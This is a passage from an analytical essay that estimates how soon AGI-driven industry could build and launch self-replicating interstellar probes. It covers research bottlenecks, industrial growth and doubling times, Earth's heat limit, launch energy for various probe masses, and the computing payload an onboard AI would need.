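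If 40% of a project's time stayed fixed and the rest took no time, the formula above would give a speed-up of 2.5. Anthropic's estimate is probably higher because its model keeps the research budget constant, so money saved on thinking can pay for more laboratory work. The extra laboratory work helps a field produce more results, but it does less to speed up a single project whose experiments have to happen in order.

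### Ways to shrink the serial share

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could also replace some experiments with simulations, run others in parallel, and devote the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to designing the most useful ones. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) similarly argues that, even where physical work limits the pace of research, AI can improve the next experiment by comparing hypotheses with past results on a scale no person could manage.

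The strongest evidence that simulation can speed up research is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratories would have needed 80 years to produce what it did in one year. Simulations are also getting faster. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that in under four weeks, Claude sped up more than 30 models of biological molecules by a factor of about four on average. But AlphaFold learned from protein structures that biologists had worked out in laboratories over decades, and no similar record exists for machines that turn asteroid rock into copies of themselves.

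Simulations can also be wrong in ways that only experiments reveal. The National Ignition Facility, a giant laser in California, was finished in 2009. Simulations predicted that within about three years it would get more fusion energy out of a fuel pellet than the laser put in. It first did so in December 2022, even though the physics of the pellet was well known and scientists had some of the world's largest computers. AI might have found the errors sooner, but it would still have needed many of the experiments that exposed them.

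The evidence for better design is more direct. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 targets and succeeded with 14, and between 22% and 35% of the designs worked. At that rate, a laboratory can often find a working protein after making a handful. Far fewer rounds of trial and error would shorten almost any engineering project, though a factory is a much larger design problem than a protein.

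Laboratories can also become faster. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes a startup called Capable that says it can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system is drug design by AI. Most of the others make and test the drugs, including on mice, and the company built its own animal facility to avoid waiting for someone else's. Blekhman takes this as evidence that AI alone does not speed up science, which seems right. It is also evidence that much of the delay in today's research comes from queues and deliveries, which enough money and organization can remove.

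Robots could eventually run experiments in many fields, but they can't yet. The Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that automated laboratories can run only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and can be prohibitively expensive. AGI would presumably improve them, but that would also take some time.

These methods would probably help some parts of a probe much more than others. Engineers can calculate a sail's path or the heat in a laser mirror quite accurately, but would find it harder to simulate how dust wears down a digging machine, or how impurities build up in a refinery that recycles its own chemicals. Self-replication probably has the largest serial share of the five technologies, and is also the furthest from existing.

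### Epoch AI's method and the probe

Epoch AI's three steps are to define a technology, fix assumptions about the AI, and estimate the time or resources the AI would need to develop the technology. Its example of a technology is a self-replicating probe that launches its copies onward at a large fraction of light speed. One could assume that each copy of the AI can replace any remote worker and runs on one H100, a common AI chip.

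Epoch AI complains that forecasters usually do something easier than work through these steps for interstellar probes. Some predict economic growth, but a hundredfold increase in world output would not show whether anyone could reach the stars. Others point out that fruit flies can double their numbers in days, which proves that physical things can grow that fast but is weak evidence about what AI could build. Armstrong and Sandberg worked through the physics of a particular probe but left out the assumptions about AI.

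Past projects give some idea of the human baseline, T0. The first atomic bomb test came six and a half years after the discovery of fission, and most of the money went into factories that produced the uranium and plutonium. Americans landed on the Moon eight years after President Kennedy proposed it. Both were crash programmes with enormous budgets, and ideas without such backing took longer. Epoch AI notes that Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites in fixed positions above the equator about 19 years before they existed. The National Ignition Facility took 25 years from the start of construction to its first success.

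These examples are all successes, so they make development look faster than it usually is. Forward's laser sail design is 42 years old and Freitas's probe design is 46, and neither has led to a working prototype. Lack of money explains much of that, so those decades don't measure how difficult the work is. Convincing stories about how something could happen quickly also tend to leave out obstacles that nobody thought of. Cotra described this to 80,000 Hours as one of the main intuitions of people who expect slow progress.

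As a rough illustration of the third step, suppose that humans would need 40 years to develop a probe, the equivalent of five Moon landing projects one after another. With AI that makes all the work outside the share s 100 times faster, the research would take a little over two years if s is 5%, about eight if it is 20%, and about sixteen if it is 40%. If humans would need a century instead, the same shares give about 6, 21 and 41 years. Cotra's estimate of a year or two, if it includes a working craft, would require s to be no more than about 4% for the 40-year programme and 1% for the century-long one.

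How fast the replicator copies itself could account for much of the range of roughly two to forty years. Engineers would want to see copies of copies working before trusting the design, because small errors could build up from one generation to the next. Each generation has to be built by the one before it, so the generations cannot run in parallel. If a replicator takes a year to copy itself, three generations take three years, and a fault that appears only in the third could mean starting again. A replicator that copies itself in a week could complete the same test in less than a month. Freitas's factory needs 500 years before it produces new probes, so nobody could watch even one full cycle before launch.

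## Estimating how fast industry and energy supply grow

The time a replicator takes to copy itself also limits how fast industry can grow on Earth. If robots could do all the work in mines, factories and power stations, those sites together could build more of themselves, even if no single robot could copy itself.

### Why automation changes the growth rate

A country that doubled its factories today would not double its output, because it would lack the workers to run the new ones. According to Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, labour is probably the only key input that people can't readily scale up along with the economy. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) adds that this is why people consume about four fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment. If factories can also build machines that do the workers' jobs, it becomes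 worthwhile to keep adding equipment, and each round of investment makes the next one larger.

The growth rate then depends on payback time. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules of energy to make and yields 10 megajoules a day, so that its energy payback time is ten days. If nothing else is scarce and all the energy goes into making more panels, then:

growth rate = 1 / payback time

doubling time = 0.69 × payback time

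The number of panels doubles in about seven days. (The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2.) The same reasoning applies to steel mills, which need steel, and to machine shops, which need machine tools. A sector's payback time is how long its equipment must run to produce enough to replace itself, including what its suppliers use. An economy can't grow faster than its slowest essential sector, and usually grows more slowly because the sectors also have to supply each other.

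The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production would raise economic growth dramatically even without automated research. Automated research would speed up the change but might not be enough to cause it on its own. A forecast that covers only how fast AI can invent things therefore omits production, which determines how much can be built.

### Forethought's three stages

Forethought divides an industrial explosion into AI-directed human labour, autonomous robot factories and nanotechnology. While humans still do the manual work, AI could advise each worker through a phone with a camera and reorganize whole firms. Forethought estimates that workers would become about twice as productive, that better organization would triple output, and that people leaving office jobs would double the manual workforce. Together, these multiply to roughly a tenfold gain, which its researchers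 think could take only a few years.

That looks like an upper estimate. The three factors probably overlap, since a firm may be unusually productive because it already employs the best workers. In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder reports that a plant near the top of a typical US industry produces only about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. He attributes about a third of the productivity spread between strong and weak plants to things AGI could fix, such as poor management. Ten times the output would also require far more ore and electricity, which better advice alone wouldn't provide.

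Forethought estimates that autonomous robot factories would have an initial doubling time of about a year. One of its two methods starts from US manufacturing, which adds value each year equal to about half of its physical capital. At that rate, reproducing the capital would take about two years, and better management by AI might cut this to a year or less. The other method estimates how soon a robot could pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year would take five months, but the cost of building new factories in a hurry raises the estimate to around a year. Forethought's appendix gives a less confident final estimate of "a few years". For comparison, the world's robot population most recently took six years to double.

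Robots also get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. Forethought expects their number to double one to five times before their cost halves, and each halving would double the growth rate. If it takes three doublings, as in the economy as a whole, the first three take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the three after that take nine months. If this pattern continued indefinitely, the number of robots would become infinite after six years. Something would stop this earlier, perhaps a type of equipment whose cost falls more slowly. Past cost reductions also took decades, and some of the experiments behind them may be hard to speed up.

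Nanotechnology, the last stage, would use very small machines because small things can copy themselves faster. Forethought supports this with examples from biology, where some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days, and rats in about six weeks. An engineer who commented on Binder's series made a similar argument about ordinary machine tools, estimating that a machine shop a fifth of normal size could double in about five weeks. Furnaces and electric motors, however, don't speed up in the same way when they shrink.

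The biological comparison leaves out the energy supply. Rats and fruit flies eat food that plants have already made, so their doubling times don't include the time it takes to build a farm. Algae collect their own energy and can double in a couple of hours, but, as Binder points out, they can't generate electricity or send power over long distances.

### What today's production methods allow

Damon Binder's 2026 series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, replaces analogies with data on what industries buy from each other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these input-output tables in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to project American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percent. Binder uses the 2017 US tables, which cover 398 industries, and asks how fast they could all grow if nobody consumed anything. In simplified form, he solves:

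x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the yearly output of each industry. For each dollar of that output, A gives the materials and services used up, D gives the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B gives the equipment needed. The growth rate g is the highest at which output still covers materials and services, replacements, and new equipment. Suppose an economy has a single industry, where each dollar of yearly output uses up 40 cents of inputs and 10 cents of replacements, and requires a dollar of equipment. The remaining 50 cents can pay for new equipment, so the economy grows at a continuous rate of 50% a year and doubles in about 17 months.

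Replacing workers costs little in this model. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. If robots cost ten times as much and AI needs ten times as much computing power, the doubling time rises from about 11 months to 18.

| What Binder calculates | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
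| Today's methods and shifts, free labour | 0.61 | 14 months | Cost of robots and computing, depletion, building delays, consumption |
| Robots and computing paid for, factories running day and night | 0.79 | 11 months | Depletion, building delays, consumption |
| The same, with depletion and building delays | 0.59 | 14 months | Consumption |
| The same, with moderate consumption | 0.32 | 26 months | Better production methods |
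| Offices and other needs of human workers removed | 1.15 | 7 months | Depletion, building delays, consumption |
| The same, but all-electric and solar-powered | 0.48 | 17 months | Building delays, consumption, better solar panels |
| Best mix of existing and past methods | 1–2 | 4–8 months | Depletion, consumption |
| Minimal solar power system only | 11–27 | 9–23 days | All other industries |

Including building delays lowers the growth rate of 1.15 per year to about 0.88, a doubling time of nine and a half months. In Binder's accounts, oil and gas equipment pays for itself in about six weeks, while a power supply built from today's solar panels takes about a year and seven months. But an economy that grew fourfold using today's methods would use up most of the world's oil, and burning enough coal to replace it would be catastrophic for the climate. So the growth rate of 0.48 is more relevant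 to a long expansion.

Other raw materials are less of a problem, because mining makes up only about 1% of output. Copper is the hardest case among the common metals. Binder estimates that in an economy ten times as large, mining copper would take about 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne, and miners would be approaching ore so poor that the energy needed jumps at least a hundredfold. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. A reader who asked about gold, which is important in electronics, calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the whole economy produces.

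Computer chips are a more serious concern. Another reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought advanced chip production would plausibly be the main bottleneck, because it is complex and new plants take a long time to build. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs and that a larger industry can make up for long lead times, but said he had not looked at the question in detail and that the bottleneck could be hidden inside a broader industry in his data. The reader's worry seems reasonable, because a table of dollar values can show that chipmaking machines are cheap relative to the whole economy, but not whether their few suppliers could double output every year.

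The fastest growth estimates based on existing production methods depend partly on going back to old ones. When labour is cheap, a 1947 steel mill with many workers and little machinery can be a better investment than a modern one. Cheap, short-lived equipment also becomes attractive, because an economy that doubles every year grows a billionfold over the life of a machine built to last 30 years.

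### The slow first doubling

These rates apply to an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry. In Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates how long the present US economy would take to become one. The US makes plenty of consumer goods but too few of the machine tools needed to make more machine tools. If people reinvest half of output and new capacity takes six months to build, energy production doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3. If they reinvest only 30% and new capacity takes a year to build, the first doubling takes almost seven years.

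Tearing down shops and offices for parts would save a few months at most. By the fourth year the model has more than 20 million robots, so growth is limited mainly by energy and raw materials.

Binder's timeline starts when robots can replace all human workers. He expects this soon after AGI, because an AI that can do every remote job should be able to control a robot, and people have used remote-controlled machines for skilled physical work since the 1940s. Forethought expects a longer gap. If it takes three years after AGI to build robots in large numbers, energy production would first double more than seven years after AGI, even with the same doubling times as in the table.

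### A power supply that doubles in weeks

Energy is the slowest sector to reproduce itself, so Binder also asks how quickly a better-designed power supply could do so. He keeps to known physics but assumes decades of engineering progress. His solar panel is a thin plastic film, like the sheeting farmers lay over crops. Robots unroll it and staple it to the ground, and it lasts one year instead of 25. Iron-air batteries store power for the night, and a transmission line carries it 1,000 kilometres.

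This system takes about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to make its materials, which would allow it to double every seven days. Including the factories that make the parts raises the doubling time to 13 days, and including the time to process materials and build those factories raises it to 16. Binder's four designs, with and without batteries and long transmission lines, have doubling times of nine to 23 days. If materials also sit for up to twelve days at every step of the supply chain, the range is roughly ten days to a month.

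Some of the parts in Binder's design don't exist yet in the form he needs. The panel uses a type of solar cell that nobody makes at scale, and researchers have run the battery's catalyst for only hundreds of hours, although it would have to last a year. At around 100 terawatts, five times present energy use, demand for caesium and iodine would exceed known reserves, though seawater contains far more iodine and other cell designs might avoid caesium. Binder also relied on the AI model Claude to size many of the factories and estimate their construction times. The doubling time is still about a month if he assumes the much heavier equipment of today's industry, which suggests that the result doesn't depend heavily on those estimates.

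Although the power supply can double in 16 days, the economy may not be able to grow that fast. When Binder makes energy free in his model of today's industry, maximum growth rises only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, a doubling every five and a half months, because machine tools and steel then become the limit. He thinks better technology could speed up mining and smelting too, but finds vehicles, robots and chips much harder to judge because their supply chains are long.

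Delays matter more as growth speeds up. If equipment would produce its own value r times a year, and each new unit takes τ years to come into use, the growth rate satisfies:

g = r × e^(−gτ)

With r at 1 and a six-month delay, the economy doubles in about a year. If the equipment were ten times as productive, the doubling time would fall only to about three months, whereas without the delay it would fall tenfold. For the whole economy to double every week, even the most complicated new factories would therefore have to open within weeks.

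### Whether anyone would build it

When Vasco Grilo shared Forethought's interview with Binder on a forum in September 2026, he commented that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. In an earlier reply to a reader, Binder, under the username djbinder, had drawn a similar distinction between how fast things will grow with existing equipment and how fast they could grow with equipment chosen for growth. He said that his first article was about what could happen.

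Binder argues elsewhere that the build-out would be hard to prevent. He concedes that regulation would slow it, but says some country would allow it because the profits would be enormous. He also argues that if a twentieth of tasks still needed humans, workers freed from the other tasks could do them until production had grown 20-fold, and he expects machines to do those tasks too by then. This is plausible for simple tasks, but less convincing if the remaining work takes rare skills or the law reserves it for a small number of licensed people.

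Weak demand is a better objection to fast growth than it first appears. One reader asked who would be buying a car every other day. Binder answers that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, but that is only a little over three doublings. Further growth would require demand for more extravagant consumption or for something else, such as an arms race, a huge expansion of computing, or a project in space. Other readers replied, correctly, that such projects have no natural limit, but the forecast then depends on what the people or AIs in charge want.

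Economists disagree about how likely explosive growth is. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews nine objections to it, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and Epoch AI's summary of the paper puts the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, a sceptic also expects AI to speed up progress, but forecasts growth orders of magnitude lower. He traces the explosive forecasts to a model in which output can grow in step with capital. Binder's model, with 398 industries, is much more detailed, but it also assumes that doubling every kind of equipment doubles output.

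### Earth's heat limit

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, and Earth can only get rid of heat by radiating it into space. Humans now use 20 terawatts. Just under six doublings would multiply that by 60, to 1,200 terawatts, which is one percent of the roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight Earth absorbs. If fission or fusion plants supplied that much energy, they would add about 2.4 watts of heat per square metre of Earth's surface. That is roughly the warming effect of all the carbon dioxide humans have added to the air, and it would eventually raise temperatures by nearly 2°C.

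*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) argues that solar and wind power avoid this problem because they redirect heat that is already there, whereas fossil and nuclear fuels add new heat. However, solar panels can also add heat if they absorb more sunlight than the ground they cover. Binder's panels would deliver about 40 watts per square metre. If they covered pale sand that reflected 25 percentage points more of the incoming sunlight than the panels do, they would add about 50 watts of heat per square metre, more than the electricity they supplied. On darker ground they would add much less. Supplying 1,200 terawatts would take about 30 million square kilometres of panels, an area the size of Africa.

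The limit is therefore not sharp. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher Shulman considers using 5% to 10% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, which would allow about nine doublings or slightly more. Even covering all of Earth's land with Binder's panels would allow only about eight.

If world energy use followed Binder's path for the US, the first two doublings would take 6.6 years. If the next four took one to two years each, industry would reach the 1% level about 11 to 15 years after full automation. Three more doublings at the same pace would add only three to six years, so the exact limit matters less than how fast industry grows.

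Further growth would have to happen mostly off the planet. Shulman suggests moving computing first, because chips in orbit can send their results back to Earth. He estimates that the rest of the solar system offers about two billion times as much solar energy and room for waste heat as Earth does. But Zhu and Zhu point out that a vacuum carries no heat away, so a data centre using gigawatts would need square kilometres of radiators. How fast solar collectors could multiply in space has to be estimated separately from how fast factories can multiply on the ground.

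A single interstellar launch might not have to wait for industry to expand into space. At 1,200 terawatts, industry on Earth would produce enough energy in under five days to match the kinetic energy of Armstrong and Sandberg's 35-tonne craft. But a society that used at most a thousandth of its yearly energy on each craft would have to expand into space first.

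## The least that a first interstellar launch requires

The 35-tonne craft in the earlier energy comparisons brakes from half the speed of light, and slower or simpler missions need much less energy. Missions would use anywhere from a few seconds' to thousands of years' worth of the world's current energy consumption, and the mass of the payload accounts for most of that difference.

### A flyby probe of a few grams

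Breakthrough Starshot, which the billionaire Yuri Milner announced in 2016, targeted Alpha Centauri, the star system that includes Proxima. *The Breakthrough Starshot System Model* (Parkin, 2018) gives a detailed design. A laser on the ground pushes a 4.1-metre-wide sail carrying a one-gram payload, and the sail and payload together weigh 3.6 grams. The laser delivers up to 200 gigawatts through an array of optics 2.7 kilometres across. After nine minutes the craft is travelling at a fifth of light speed. It then has 1.9 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of kinetic energy, and the launcher has drawn 63 GWh from its batteries, an efficiency of 2.9%. The electricity for each launch would cost about $6 million, and the launcher itself $8 billion.

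That price assumes lasers at one cent per watt. Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* puts the current price at $100 per watt, so 200 gigawatts of lasers would cost $20 trillion. The physicist James Benford, who led Starshot's sail team, thinks prices need to fall by a factor of a hundred to a thousand. Parkin based his one cent on nearly automated production, which long ago brought the microwave generators in ovens down to that price. An industrial explosion would provide this kind of production, so a Starshot flyby could be one of its earlier results.

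A launch would require more than cheap lasers. Benford's *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)* (2026) describes a newer Starshot design with 100 million small lasers that have to act as one, and puts the array's size and power at about five orders of magnitude beyond the state of the art. Researchers have so far combined tens of lasers in a laboratory, according to Scientific American. The sail also has to keep itself centred on the beam, because by the end of the acceleration a signal takes more than two minutes to travel from the laser to the sail and back. At Alpha Centauri, the probe has to aim a faint laser at the Sun and send home about 100 kilobytes of data.

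Work on Starshot has largely stopped. Its director, Pete Worden, told Scientific American that he had put the programme "on hold", and the magazine describes the plan as abandoned. Benford (2026), in *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)*, objects that the project paused in 2024 to restructure, after its first phase had looked for fatal flaws and found credible solutions to the main problems. He rates the results at technology readiness level 2 out of 9, meaning that engineers have formulated the concept but not demonstrated it. Milner had pledged $100 million, and Benford estimates that the first phase cost about $25 million. Kelvin Long, an engineer who worked on the project, expected a launch in perhaps 30 or 40 years. Because so little money was spent, the slow progress since 2016 is weak evidence about how long the work would take an economy with AGI.

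A flyby probe can be large. In the 1970s, members of the British Interplanetary Society designed Daedalus, a fusion rocket that would pass Barnard's Star at about 12% of light speed. *Xenology* gives its launch mass as 54,000 tons, including 50,000 tons of fuel, and estimates that research and development would take 20 years. The fuel included helium-3, which is so rare on Earth that the designers planned to mine it from the atmospheres of giant planets. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, reports a scenario by the engineer Robert Freeland in which this mining becomes possible only after 2500. His date assumes that people settle the solar system gradually, so it would not apply to robots that double their numbers every year. Even so, a rocket that needs fuel from the giant planets is unlikely to be the first interstellar craft to launch.

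### How light a replicator could be

Armstrong and Sandberg consider replicators weighing between 30 grams and 500 tonnes. The upper figure comes from Robert Freitas's 1980 design, which started with Daedalus and added what it would need to stop and copy itself. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas listed 86 kinds of device and converted them into quantities of 84 chemical elements. Centauri Dreams' *Autonomy and the Interstellar Probe* (2013) describes thirteen kinds of robot, including miners, metallurgists and repairers. An early draft of Freitas's *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (1980) assumes space manufacturing about ten times better than that of its day and gives a generation time of roughly 1,000 years, twice the figure Armstrong and Sandberg cite.

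Armstrong and Sandberg treat 500 tonnes as a reasonable upper limit for a replicator because Freitas assumed so little new technology. That is sensible if his list was complete, but nobody has tested it by building the factory. A single machine for printing the most advanced computer chips weighs about 150 tonnes, and a chip plant needs many other machines. A replicator that made chips with today's methods could easily weigh more than 500 tonnes.

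Armstrong and Sandberg base their case for a 30-gram replicator on living things. Some bacteria that copy themselves weigh less than a trillionth of a gram, the smallest seeds about a millionth of a gram, and the smallest acorns one gram. They describe an acorn as a solar-powered machine that builds a giant factory for making more acorns. A replicator on an asteroid would have a harder task than an acorn in soil, because it would have to move around to place its first solar collectors and extract its materials from rock. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that centipedes can move over rough ground and roots can extract minerals, and conclude that 30 grams "does not seem unreasonable", including the AI and the manipulator arms.

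This argument shows that a very light object can start a large construction project, but not that 30 grams is enough for this one. An acorn grows in air and water, among microbes that have already broken down the soil, and it makes wood and leaves from a small number of common elements. A probe's seed would have to make metals, electronics and eventually a launcher for its copies, in a vacuum. No calculation connects the acorn's one gram to the probe's 30. The paper also concedes that no known engineering route leads to the smallest self-copying machine it lists, a theoretical molecular assembler. It assumes that humans will eventually be able to do anything that nature does.

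In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*, Sandberg said that critics of the paper should probably concentrate on rocket efficiency and credible payload sizes. He also wanted better designs for self-replicating installations, with firmer numbers for the seed's mass and how long it takes to copy itself.

The existing engineering studies favour heavier machines. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* considers large replicators more feasible than microscopic ones with near-term human abilities. Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, propose a small spacecraft that could reproduce 70% of its own mass, with microchips and other small electronics brought from home. A 100-kilogram probe of this kind would need 30 kilograms of imported parts for each copy, so the parts for ten copies would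 weigh 300 kilograms, three times as much as the probe.

AGI might find a much lighter design, and the existence of seeds is a good reason not to rule one out. But nobody knows how to design a 30-gram replicator, whereas the 500-tonne figure at least comes from an attempt to itemize a machine. Forecasters should put most of their probability between the two masses, and only a small probability on a 30-gram replicator in the first years after AGI.

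### The energy for one launch

Suppose that a replicator cruises at 10% of light speed and brakes with a fission rocket. The relativistic rocket equation gives the mass that has to leave for each kilogram that arrives:

m0 / m1 = exp[ artanh(v/c) / (u/c) ]

Here m0 is the mass that leaves, m1 the mass that arrives, v the cruising speed, u the exhaust speed and c the speed of light. Armstrong and Sandberg put the exhaust speed of a fission rocket at 0.0397c. If v is 0.1c, the term in brackets is 0.1003 / 0.0397, or 2.53, and the mass ratio m0/m1 is 12.5. A 30-gram replicator therefore needs a launch mass of 0.38 kilograms, and a 500-tonne replicator needs about 6,260 tonnes.

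The kinetic energy is:

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1 / √(1 − v²/c²)

At 0.1c (γ = 1.00504), each kilogram has 4.5 × 10^14 joules of kinetic energy. The light craft needs 1.7 × 10^14 joules, or 47 GWh. If the launcher converts half of the energy it draws into kinetic energy, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, it draws 94 GWh, about what a large power station generates in four days. The heavy craft needs 2.8 × 10^21 joules, as much as the world now uses in four and a half years. Launcher losses raise that to nine years' worth.

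In the table below, the launcher is 50% efficient in every row except Starshot's, which uses Parkin's figures.

| Mission | Mass at launch | Cruising speed | Energy the launcher draws | How long the world takes to use as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starshot flyby probe | 3.6 g | 20% of light speed | 63 GWh | 11 seconds |
| 1-kilogram probe that stops | 12.5 kg | 10% | 3,100 GWh | 9 minutes |
| 30-gram replicator | 0.38 kg | 10% | 94 GWh | 17 seconds |
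| 500-tonne replicator | 6,260 tonnes | 10% | 1.6 billion GWh | 9 years |
| 500-tonne replicator, slower | 640 tonnes | 1% | 1.6 million GWh | 3 days |
| 1,000 replicators of 30 grams | 380 kg | 10% | 94,000 GWh | 5 hours |
| 1,000 replicators of 500 tonnes | 6.3 million tonnes | 10% | 1.6 trillion GWh | 9,000 years |

The ability to replicate increases launch energy only by adding mass to the probe. A 30-gram replicator takes less energy to send than a one-kilogram probe that can stop but not replicate, and both take far less than Daedalus, which never slows down.

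Speed matters almost as much as mass. A 500-tonne replicator travelling at 1% of light speed would take 420 years to reach Proxima Centauri, but it would need about a thousandth of the energy of a faster one because it is slower and carries much less braking fuel. A sender who cared only about departing could launch a heavy probe fairly early, although the probe would have to work after four centuries in space. Senders would have to wait for more energy mainly if they wanted a heavy replicator to arrive within decades.

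The exhaust speed of about 11,900 kilometres per second is optimistic. It is more than a thousand times that of the nuclear engines tested in the 1960s. Those engines used fission to heat hydrogen, whereas this rocket would have to turn nearly all the energy of fission directly into thrust. Armstrong and Sandberg say their claim to be conservative may be weakest on fission efficiency. Halving the exhaust speed would square the mass ratio, raising it from 12.5 to 157. The 30-gram replicator would then leave as a 4.7-kilogram craft, which would still take little energy to launch, but launching the heavy replicator would take more than a century of present world energy use.

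A worse problem for small fission rockets is critical mass. A bare sphere of uranium-235 needs about 50 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction, and even the best arrangement in water needs most of a kilogram. The 0.38-kilogram craft can carry less than that, so the rocket in the calculation would not run. Even the 35-tonne craft would have trouble near the end of its braking, when most of its fuel was gone. If a working engine raised the launch mass to one tonne, the launcher would use about as much energy as the world uses in half a day, which is thousands of times more than 94 GWh but still feasible.

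A craft might also brake with a magnetic sail instead of a rocket. The sail is a loop of superconducting wire whose field pushes against the thin gas between the stars. In the interview with MIRI, Sandberg cites a calculation that such a sail could slow a craft from 99% of light speed to ordinary planetary speeds in about two centuries. He and Armstrong left magnetic sails out of their paper to keep the estimate conservative. He has also considered sending part of the craft ahead to slow the payload by shining a laser back at it.

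### The launcher may be harder than the energy

A coilgun, a line of electromagnets that pull a projectile along without touching it, could plausibly be 50% efficient. But a craft accelerating at nearly 15,000 times Earth's gravity, as Parkin's sail does at the start, would need a coilgun about three million kilometres long to reach a tenth of light speed, which is eight times the distance to the Moon. A 30-gram replicator would need the same length as a 500-tonne one. The magnets could float separately in space, but somebody would have to build them and keep them aligned. Sandberg told MIRI that such launchers look feasible but cumbersome, and that lasers are probably a better subject for research.

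A laser can stay on the ground, but it wastes more energy. Light that bounces off a slow-moving sail keeps most of its energy, so accelerating even a perfectly reflective sail to 0.1c converts less than a tenth of the light's energy into kinetic energy. If the whole system were 2% efficient, the 0.38-kilogram craft would need about seven minutes of world energy use instead of 17 seconds, before counting the mass of its sail. The 6,260-tonne craft would need more than 200 years of world energy use.

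According to Benford, when designers of such systems minimize cost, speed falls with the fourth root of mass, so halving the speed allows 16 times the mass. This rule suggests that Parkin's launcher could push about 310 grams to 6.5% of light speed, for a flight of 65 years. If half of that mass were sail, the rest would be enough for a 30-gram replicator and the fuel to stop it, provided a fission rocket could work at that size. This is a rough extrapolation, but it implies that a very light replicator might need a launcher little bigger than the one for a flyby.

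Launching a one-tonne craft, rather than one of a few hundred grams, would probably require building large structures in space, even with newer sail materials. Parkin describes a 1984 design by Robert Forward in which a laser pushes a one-tonne metal sail to 11% of light speed over three years. The laser's power is only 65 gigawatts, but its light has to pass through an optic 1,000 kilometres wide to stay focused on the distant sail. Newer materials absorb far less light, so sails made from them can accelerate faster and finish accelerating closer to home, which makes the optic smaller.

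A launcher can be reused, so a fleet takes fewer resources per craft than a single launch. With heavy replicators, sending a thousand craft would take as much energy as the world now uses in 9,000 years. A swarm that captured 0.1% of sunlight and turned a third of it into useful power would supply that in less than a minute. Dust limits how far each craft can safely go. Sandberg told MIRI that a fast, unshielded probe might travel only about 1,000 parsecs (3,300 light years) inside a galaxy, so a fleet would need shielding or have to spread in stages.

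### Carrying an intelligence

A probe that mines and builds at another star can't wait years for an answer from Earth whenever something goes wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, Hein and Baxter (2018) argue that a probe with fixed training would do badly in surroundings unlike its training data, even if it could print its own spare parts. They associate making replicas with a more capable type of probe that can also form and test its own hypotheses. But Sandberg told MIRI that a lower level of intelligence might be adequate, since many animals build elaborate structures without much general intelligence. In a forecast that starts at AGI, the capability mostly exists already, and the remaining work is to make the hardware light enough and protect it from radiation.

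Past estimates of the payload ran to hundreds of tonnes. In *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* (2016), Hein assumed that a probe would need 10^20 operations per second to match a human brain. He started with a supercomputer that performed 25 billion operations per second per kilogram and assumed a 100,000-fold improvement by 2050. That gave a 40-tonne computer, with 100 tonnes of solar cells to power it, 100 tonnes of radiators to cool it and 20 tonnes of other equipment. Hein and Baxter kept this estimate for around 2050 and projected dozens of tonnes for around 2060. Centauri Dreams reports that continuing their trend would bring the payload down to about a kilogram by 2090.

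Hardware has since made much of that improvement. A standard server with eight H100 chips, which went on sale in 2022, weighs about 130 kilograms and does roughly 8 × 10^15 operations per second. That is about 2,400 times as many operations per kilogram as Hein's starting point, though at lower precision. Reaching 10^20 operations per second would still take about 1,600 tonnes of these servers, and none of them could survive decades of cosmic radiation.

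The bigger change is that an AI seems to need far less computing than Hein assumed. One such server, with less than a ten-thousandth of that computing, can already run language models that do many kinds of skilled written work. If AGI could run on one too, the computer would use about 10 kilowatts, and its solar cells and radiators would add only about 20 kilograms by Hein's figures. The payload would weigh 150 kilograms instead of 260 tonnes. Sending that mass to another star at a tenth of light speed, and stopping it there, would take about as much energy as the world now uses in a day.

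Language models may be the wrong kind of AI for this work. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* argues that they suit the human social world better than an unfamiliar physical one, and favours systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols. A different design might need more or less computing power. It would also need sensors and a lot of practice with real machines, though it could practise before launch.

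Fitting AGI into 30 grams is much harder, but the AI could run slowly. A computer that runs a thousand times slower needs roughly a thousandth of the power, and the delay would matter little after decades of travel. Storage is already light, since a memory card that holds a terabyte weighs less than a gram. The replicator could also start with a simple control program and load the full AI once it had built a bigger computer. So intelligence no longer seems to require a heavy probe, as it seemed to in 2016. If a probe must be heavy, the more likely reason is now its mining and manufacturing equipment.

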